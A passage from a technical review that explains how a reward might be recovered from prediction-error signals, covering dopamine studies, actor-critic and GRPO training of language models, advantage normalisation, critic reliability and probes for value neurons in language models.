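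In all of these cases, the channels share one reward, but that may not be true of every dopamine neuron. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, gave rats either a different number of drops than they expected or a different flavour. Dopamine neurons fired more for extra drops, and also when only the flavour changed. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, had already found that groups of dopamine neurons carry information about what was unexpected.

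If a rat expects a drink worth 10 and gets an equally good drink of another flavour, the reward prediction error should be 0. If its dopamine neurons instead respond to the new flavour with a signal of 3, an observer would recover a reward of 13. The extra 3 would disappear once the rat got used to the flavour, so the rat might seem to have briefly preferred it.

One reward can therefore be recovered from many channels if they all receive that reward and the observer knows each one's gain, discount factor and value. Agreement between the rewards recovered from different channels would be a useful check. If different channels predict different things, such as food, water or flavour, the subtraction gives a separate answer for each. Combining these answers into one reward would require knowing how much each thing matters to the animal, which might have to be inferred from its choices.

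### Whether dopamine carries prediction errors at all

Jeong and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic challenge in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, where they argue that dopamine does not signal a temporal-difference error. In their model, ANCCR, an animal that receives a reward looks back at which events preceded it, and whether they did so more often than their overall frequency would predict. The animal uses this comparison to estimate which events cause reward. Dopamine then signals how strongly an event is linked to a meaningful outcome, after accounting for other possible causes.

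The two accounts make similar predictions for many simple experiments, since a cue that reliably precedes reward has a high value and a strong causal link to it. Researchers therefore turned to tasks that weaken the link without changing how often reward follows the cue. Jeong and colleagues argued that their model, unlike temporal-difference learning, could explain dopamine in such tasks.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, added a control to separate the accounts. They first taught mice that water followed odour A 75 percent of the time. They then gave some mice extra water without warning, and gave others the same amount of extra water after a new odour, C. In both groups, half of all rewards now followed odour A, so looking back from rewards to the cues before them does little to distinguish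 the two groups.

Mice given unannounced water licked less after odour A, and their dopamine response to the odour fell steeply. Mice given announced water hardly changed their licking, and their dopamine response fell much less. ANCCR predicted similar dopamine responses in the two groups. The researchers tried 21,000 combinations of its settings, and none reproduced the difference.

Temporal-difference learning can explain the result. Unannounced water raises the value of the gap between trials, because a drink could arrive at any moment. Odour A then raises the value from a higher starting point, so its prediction error is smaller. Announced water raises the value of the gap less, because the mouse still has to wait for odour C and then for the drink.

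This explanation works only if the model represents the gap between trials suitably. A model with no states between trials predicts no change in the response to odour A, and one in which the mouse times the gap perfectly predicts similar falls in both groups. The best model divides the gap into early and late parts, and the mouse becomes more confident over time that the next trial is near. Qian and colleagues also trained small neural networks to predict reward from the same odours and drinks. The networks learned similar states without anyone specifying them, and their prediction errors matched the dopamine recordings. This partly answers the objection that modellers with so much freedom to choose the states can fit almost anything.

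An observer who left out the value of the gap would recover a false penalty for odour A, like the one for juice offers in the monkey example.

Qian and colleagues' result is strong evidence against ANCCR in its published form, but the dispute continues. In Mesa (2026), *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, says that Campbell and colleagues' findings do not "totally rule out" his account, because his account also involves comparing the current state with the previous one. In the same article, the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw supports the prediction-error account but says it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value in the first place.

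The subtraction is meant to help answer Daw's question, but whether it works depends on how the dispute is resolved. If dopamine carries a prediction error along with other signals, an observer may be able to separate them and recover the reward. If dopamine instead measures causal links, the observer has no error signal to start from. The dopamine response to an odour would then no longer equal a rise in value, so subtracting that rise would not leave the reward.

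## Value heads, critics and language models

In an artificial learner, the training program computes the prediction error, so researchers don't have to debate which signal carries it. Many such programs use an actor-critic method, which trains a policy (the actor) together with an estimate of value (the critic). The critic may be a separate network or a value head, an extra output layer on the network that chooses the actions.

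The agent acts for a while, and the program logs the reward at each step. The critic gives a value for each state the agent visited, and the program computes the prediction errors from these values and the rewards. It then makes actions with positive errors more likely and corrects the critic. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a widely used method of this kind.

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) describes the usual setup for language models. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, and the action is the next token. A grader scores the finished response, every earlier token has a reward of 0, and γ is commonly 1. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the value of an unfinished answer is the chance that the model will get it right.

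The program computes the error from a logged reward, so the subtraction is exact but usually returns a number the engineer already has. It is more useful when the program clips, rescales or adds bonuses to the reward before computing the error. The log may then hold only the original reward, while the subtraction gives the one used in training.

### Undoing an advantage estimate

Many programs save advantages instead of individual errors. An advantage estimates how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, calculate it by adding up the current error and all later ones, with a further factor of γλ for each step of delay:

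Â(t) = δ(t) + γλδ(t + 1) + (γλ)²δ(t + 2) + …

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses, unrelated to the λ that multiplied entropy earlier. A lower λ makes the estimate less noisy but more dependent on the critic being right. Everything after the first term is γλ times the next advantage, so

δ(t) = Â(t) − γλÂ(t + 1)

The last step has no next advantage, so its error equals its advantage. The table applies this to the chain A → B → C → end, with γ = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and a critic that currently values C at 5 and every other state at 0.

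| Step | Saved advantage | Error after undoing the sum | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3.04 | 3.04 − 0.45 × 6.75 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |
| B to C | 6.75 | 6.75 − 0.45 × 5 = 4.5 | 4.5 + 0 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 |
| C to end | 5 | 5 | 5 + 5 − 0 = 10 |

Schulman and colleagues point out that the prediction error is a shaped reward, with the critic's value as the potential. The advantage is a discounted sum of these shaped rewards, so to recover the reward from it, the observer first undoes the sum and then the shaping.

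If λ is 1, the advantage at a step is the total discounted reward from that step onward minus the value. If γ is also 1 and a language model receives a single score at the end, adding the advantage to the value at any one token therefore gives the score.

An observer who assumes λ̂ when the true value is λ adds γ(λ − λ̂)Â(t + 1) to the recovered reward. In the chain, assuming λ is 1 would produce a false penalty of 2.25 for the step from B to C. This mistake is easy to make because λ may differ between responses in the same batch. With λ fixed at 0.99, the advantage of the first token in a 1,000-token response would give the final error a weight of about 0.00004. Qi and colleagues avoid such a small weight by setting λ to 1 − 1/(0.4L) for a response of L tokens, which is 0.975 for 100 tokens and 0.9975 for 1,000. They also use a separate λ of 1 to calculate the critic's targets, so their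 logs could contain two sets of advantages that need different corrections.

### Normalised advantages

Before updating the policy, many programs also subtract the batch's mean advantage, m, and divide by its standard deviation, s. Undoing the sum then gives

Ã(t) − γλÃ(t + 1) = [δ(t) − (1 − γλ)m] / s

where Ã is the normalised advantage. This is an error signal with an unknown gain and zero point, as in a neural recording, and the right relative gain is 1/s. Suppose the batch containing our chain has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. An observer who took the normalised advantages for raw ones would recover 7 instead of 10 for the last step, and a penalty of about 2.5 for the step from B to C.

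The gain also changes from batch to batch. Qi and colleagues explain that raw advantages should shrink towards zero as a policy approaches the best one, but normalisation scales them up. Subtracting the mean can turn a small positive advantage into a negative one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the mean and standard deviation are noisy in small batches.

An observer who has the values can usually find s and m. In a language model that receives only a final score, every earlier transition is unrewarded and gives an equation in s and m. The readings contain no noise, so two transitions with different changes in value are enough. But if γ and λ are both 1, m drops out of these equations, and the observer can recover the batch's scores only up to a shared constant.

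Training programs sometimes keep the raw advantages after normalising them. *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026), a paper on dividing goods fairly, describes a program that uses normalised advantages for the policy update and the originals to train the critic. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, compares normalising within small batches, within groups of responses to one prompt, and not at all. The choice made no significant difference to the results, so one cannot tell from performance which method a developer used.

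### A saved critic without a reward log

Suppose an observer has the trained policy and critic but no record of rewards or errors. The observer can run the agent and read the drop in value on each transition:

V(current) − γV(next) = r − δ

The result differs from the reward by the critic's prediction error. For a fully trained rat in the maze, the result is correct along the right-hand route, at 0 for entering the corridor and 10 for the pellet. For the crumb, the result is 9 instead of 4 because it leaves out the error of −5 for turning left.

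With these readings as rewards, turning left earns 9 and turning right earns 0.9 × 10 = 9. They tie because a drop in value is a shaping term with nothing added to it, so it can't make any policy better than another. To recover the rat's preferences, the observer has to add back the missing errors, for example by estimating them from how often the policy chooses each action. Averaging over possible next states, as the inverse Bellman operator does, removes the effect of chance outcomes but doesn't restore the preferences.

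Luck strongly affects a language model's results, because the model picks each token partly at random. Suppose a model solves a problem and scores 1. An accurate critic estimates the chance of success as 0.4 at the start, 0.9 after the key step and 1 once the answer is complete. Another critic estimates it as 0.6 throughout.

| Step | Real reward | Accurate critic, before and after | Reading | Flat critic, before and after | Reading |
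|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model finds the key step | 0 | 0.4, 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0 |
| Model completes the answer | 0 | 0.9, 1 | −0.1 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0 |
| Grader scores the answer | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.6, 0 | 0.6 |

The accurate critic gives the right score but a false penalty for the best step in the solution. The flat critic gives the right reward for both unrewarded steps, but its last reading would be 0.6 even for a wrong answer. Each critic's readings add up to its first estimate, however the response turns out. Including the prediction errors would give the right reward on every step with either critic.

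Critics trained with standard PPO look more like the flat one. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) cut off each of 64 responses to maths problems at 19 points. From each point, they had the model finish the response between 128 and 256 times and counted how often it succeeded. The success rate often jumped from one point to the next while the critic's estimate hardly moved, and sometimes the estimate moved in the opposite direction.

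Li and colleagues trace part of this to the training target, which is the same final score, R, at every token. The critic's average squared error over a response then splits into two parts:

average of (V − R)² = (average V − R)² + variance of V within the response

The second part penalises any change in the estimate during the response, even a correct one. Neighbouring states also share nearly all their tokens, so they push the critic in similar directions. In a simple maze game where the researchers could calculate the true values, the critic's values became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew. *Hista and Numca* (2026) reports a similar collapse, in which the critic's estimates were almost equal to the average score of all responses to the same prompt.

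A critic's values don't have to be flat. When Li and colleagues trained the critic at only a few widely spaced points in each response, its squared error at 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through a response fell by 36, 11 and 21 percent respectively. The average score of the smaller of their two models on seven maths benchmarks also rose from 37.6 to 45.6 percent.

Training statistics may not reveal a poor critic. When λ is below 1, the critic's target includes the critic's own earlier predictions, which makes the target easy to match. Qi and colleagues saw a critic's predictions account for nearly all the variance in such a target while the policy's training remained unstable. They also found value heads that gave estimates below 0 or above 1, although every score was 0 or 1. An observer who read the last value as the reward could therefore recover an impossible score.

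The critic may also be out of date. As *TPPO* (2026) explains, it estimates the success of the policy that produced the training responses, and each update changes that policy. Some critics also need extra input. Qi and colleagues gave theirs the reference answer or an official solution, which the policy never saw. An observer would need this material to run the critic as intended, but could then read what the grader checked for directly from it, without any subtraction.

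### Critics in unfamiliar situations

To predict how a critic would value new situations, an observer has to know how it generalises. Some of the clearest evidence comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past hazards to reach a coin. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on randomly generated levels, and it failed about 1 in 200 of them. The coin was the only reward, so the value was the discounted chance of finishing the level.

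"Understanding RL Vision" finds the value function's mistakes by searching for unusually large or small advantages, which requires a reward log. In one case the value jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because a shape in the background resembled a coin. If the coin is worth 1 and reward is estimated as the drop in value between steps, this jump would look like a penalty of about 0.03, followed by a reward of the same size. In another case the value fell from 94 to 85 percent for one step because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. That would look like a reward of 0.09, followed by a similar penalty. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

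When Hilton and colleagues trained agents on only 100 levels, the value rose smoothly as the agent advanced. They suspect that the network had memorised the number of steps left. Such a critic could give perfect readings on those levels, because the readings stay at 0 until the agent reaches the coin if the value grows exactly in line with the discount factor. But the network relied on irrelevant background objects, and the agents completed only 62 to 64 percent of new levels, compared with over 99.9 percent of training levels. Accurate readings in training are therefore weak evidence that a critic responds to whatever earns the reward.

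In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where a coin, worth a reward of 10, was always next to the wall at the far right. They compared the critic's values for images with and without a coin. The values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

Suppose someone moves the coin to the middle of the level, where this critic gives a value of 6. Collecting the coin ends the level, so the value drops by 6, as it would if the level ended there without a coin. An observer who also had the prediction error, 10 − 6 = 4, would still recover the correct reward of 10.

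Later work helps observers choose where to test a critic. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a game in which the agent needs keys to open chests, but only the chests give a reward. Levels with 10 keys and 3 chests distinguish an agent that pursues keys only to open chests from one that also pursues them for their own sake, while levels with 3 keys and 10 chests barely do, because every key is useful. If an observer checks a critic only on levels where keys are scarce, the critic could still assign the wrong value to spare keys.

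Critics for language models also become less reliable away from their training data. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares a standard critic with one that reasons in text before giving its estimate. The reasoning critic was modestly more accurate on familiar problems, but on harder competition problems its squared error was less than half the standard critic's. The standard critic also got worse as training moved the policy away from its starting point.

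A policy can do well despite a poor critic, so an agent's good performance doesn't guarantee that its critic's values are informative. In the robot-control experiments in *WCM* (2026), performance in unfamiliar conditions rose and then fell, apparently because the critic overfitted. Replacing the critic's estimate with 0 everywhere improved performance in those conditions at a similar level of performance in familiar ones.

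### Training without a critic

Many language models are trained without a critic, so there is none to save. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for example, samples several responses to the same prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage. This advantage is the response's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the growing popularity of such methods to the heavy resource use and instability of critic training.

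If four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Scores of 6, 5, 5 and 5, or of 100, 0, 0 and 0, would give the same advantages. The observer can compare the rewards of responses to the same prompt, but can't compare rewards across prompts unless the log also contains each group's average and standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages preserve the differences between scores but not their absolute level.

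Without a critic, the observer could estimate the value of a half-written response by having the model finish it many times and averaging the scores. But this method can't recover the reward, because scoring the finished responses requires it.

Researchers are still divided over whether to bring critics back. GRPO has to wait for every response in a group, which wastes time when a model works as an agent and some attempts take much longer than others. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one response per prompt and compare it with the average of the whole batch. Without a critic, their training of a 30-billion-parameter model remained stable for 1,450 updates. Qi and colleagues also use one response per prompt but keep a critic, and match or exceed a group-based method on maths. In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO did better on reasoning problems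 and a simple critic-based method did better on tasks with many turns. They therefore start with group comparisons and switch to the critic once the critic has had time to learn.

Developers normally discard the critic after training, so an observer may receive a model without the critic it was trained with. *SAPO* (2026) instead represents the policy, state values and action values in a single model, so releasing the whole model would also release its values.

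### Drift penalties and reward heads

Language-model training often includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty for each token is

β log[π(token) / π_ref(token)]

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the current and reference models give the token, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a token whose probability has doubled costs the model about 0.07.

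Li and colleagues note that the reward on each step may include this penalty, although they set it to zero in their experiments. With the penalty included, the subtraction returns −0.07 for that token, which is correct but comes from the penalty rather than the grader. The penalty also changes as the policy changes, so the recovered reward will drift during training even if the recordings are accurate. To isolate the grader's score, the observer has to run the reference model and add the penalty back.

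Other programs put the penalty in the loss function, as *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) does. The penalty then affects the policy but is not part of the rewards, so the subtraction cannot recover it.

A drift penalty can make a saved critic more useful. If training has reached its optimum and the critic's values include future penalties, the penalty on each token equals the action's value minus the state's value. The penalty then provides the prediction error, and adding it to the drop in value gives the grader's reward. This is the earlier formula for entropy-regularised agents, with a reference model added. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so the recovered reward would be approximate at best.

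The subtraction is unnecessary for agents that predict reward directly. MuZero and Dreamer, which plan with a learned model of their environment, do this with an output called a reward head. Similarly, when developers train a language model on human preferences, a separate reward model usually supplies the score, and anyone with a copy can query it. A reward head can still be wrong in unfamiliar states, as a critic can, because its output is a learned prediction.

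### Value and "dopamine" neurons in language models

A model without a value head may still contain information about its chances of success. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) looks for this information with probes, small networks that learn to predict a quantity from a model's internal activity. Each layer of a language model passes on a list of numbers, and the paper calls each position in the list a neuron.

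Xu and colleagues trained a value probe by temporal-difference learning, with a final reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then removed the inputs the probe relied on least. Fewer than 1 percent of the neurons predicted success about as well as all of them did, and they call these value neurons.

Before the model started its answer, the probe's predictions were only modestly accurate. Given one problem the model would solve and one it wouldn't, the probe ranked them correctly about 67 percent of the time, averaged over four models and two benchmarks. Ranking them by question length alone was correct 62 percent of the time, and was more accurate than the probe for the smallest model. At the end of a response, the probe's accuracy was above 80 percent in most cases.

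To test whether the neurons matter, Xu and colleagues set 1 percent of them to zero in one layer at a time. The model normally solved 75.2 percent of the problems in MATH500, a maths benchmark. The table compares the effects of removing value neurons, random neurons, and neurons chosen by Wanda, a standard measure of a neuron's importance.

| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Wanda's neurons removed |
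|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

Removing value neurons from layer 2 also lowered scores on two other reasoning benchmarks, but hardly affected two tests of factual recall. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons may be specific to reward. But factual questions usually need only short answers, so removing neurons that keep a long chain of reasoning coherent could produce the same pattern, even if those neurons don't represent value.

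Xu and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary. A probe trained on different responses might select different neurons. The selected neurons may also overlap with those that have unusually large activity, so removing them could do damage for other reasons. In four further comparisons with such unusual neurons and weights, all in layer 2, value neurons still had the largest effect. Xu and colleagues credit an independent, preregistered replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results. They haven't tested models with more than 32 billion parameters.

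The value neurons seem to exist before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1 percent in a base model with the top 1 percent in each of two models that other developers had trained from it with reinforcement learning. Of the neurons selected in either the base model or a given descendant, 28 to 29 percent were selected in both, against 0.5 percent expected by chance. These neurons may therefore reflect a general ability to judge how work on a problem is going, rather than the value estimate from a particular training run.

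### Why the error labels can't reveal a reward

Xu and colleagues also trained a second probe to predict prediction errors, and call the neurons it relies on dopamine neurons. They divided each response into paragraphs and let the model finish the response several times from the end of each one. The share of correct answers gave an estimated value, V̂, and the error label for paragraph t was

δ(t) = γV̂(t) − V̂(t − 1)

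with γ at 0.99999. This formula has no reward term. The reward enters only through the last value, which Xu and colleagues set to 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Putting these labels into the subtraction gives

r(t) = δ(t) + V̂(t − 1) − γV̂(t) = 0

for every paragraph, including the last. For example, if the estimated values are 0.4, 0.9 and finally 1, the labels are about 0.5 and 0.1. Subtracting the changes in value leaves 0 both times, although the model earned a reward of 1.

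The subtraction would still give 0 with any other reward. If the researchers had scored answers for brevity instead of correctness, the values and labels would have changed together. Their value probe uses a slightly different formula, which adds a final step whose error is the reward minus the last value. The subtraction does return the reward on that step, but only because the researchers used the reward to calculate the error.

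Replacing the labels with the outputs of the two probes wouldn't help. Perfect probes would reproduce the zeros, and any nonzero result would come from the probes' own mistakes, which could be large. Even for paragraphs where the estimated chance of success changed by more than 0.3, the rank correlation between the second probe's output and the labels averaged only 0.28 across layers.

Xu and colleagues wanted a signal of progress, not a way to recover reward, so this isn't a flaw in their work. The change in the chance of success is a sensible measure of progress. When they used the probe to choose among four possible next paragraphs, accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3 percent across three models, compared with 66.1 percent for choosing at random and 67.3 percent for the best alternative.

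To recover an unknown reward, an observer would need to identify the error signal without using that reward to calculate it. A language model that learns within a single prompt might be used to test this. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 70B on simple reinforcement-learning tasks, with past choices and rewards written into the prompt. They found internal features that resembled prediction errors. An observer could identify such features on some tasks, apply the subtraction to new tasks with the rewards hidden from the analysis, and then compare the recovered rewards with those in the prompts.

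### Comparison with brains

A critic's values and errors are in the same units, so the observer doesn't have to calibrate them unless the program has normalised the advantages. The observer can also return the model to exactly the same state as often as necessary, which no one can do with a mouse. Li and colleagues restarted one half-written response up to 256 times, and Langosco and colleagues could compare a scene with and without its coin. The training code also shows whether the recorded value is the one in the prediction error, which is still an open question for the orbitofrontal cortex.

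It is much harder to tell whether the policy uses that value when it acts. The critic influences the policy during training, but the policy can run without it afterwards. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting their CoinRun agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's value was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed it should have stayed there or come back. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. Apparently the policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall. An observer who recovered a reward from this critic would have been wrong about the coin and about what the agent would do.

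A policy and a critic that share a network can depend on the same neurons. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that played the video game Pong with only three active neurons in one layer. One of them carried almost no information about which action to take but had a correlation of 0.52 with value. Removing it lowered the agent's score from 19.4 to 7.4, so the policy depended on it, but perhaps for information other than value, such as something about the ball that is useful only in combination with the other two neurons.

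The same doubt applies to the value neurons of Xu and colleagues, since removing a neuron destroys all the information it carries. A more informative test would raise or lower the estimated value of one option, leave the model's other information intact, and check whether the model's choices shift as predicted. Xu and colleagues suggest targeted steering of these neurons as a next step. This would be like stimulating the striatum, but measuring the model's choices instead of the dopamine response.
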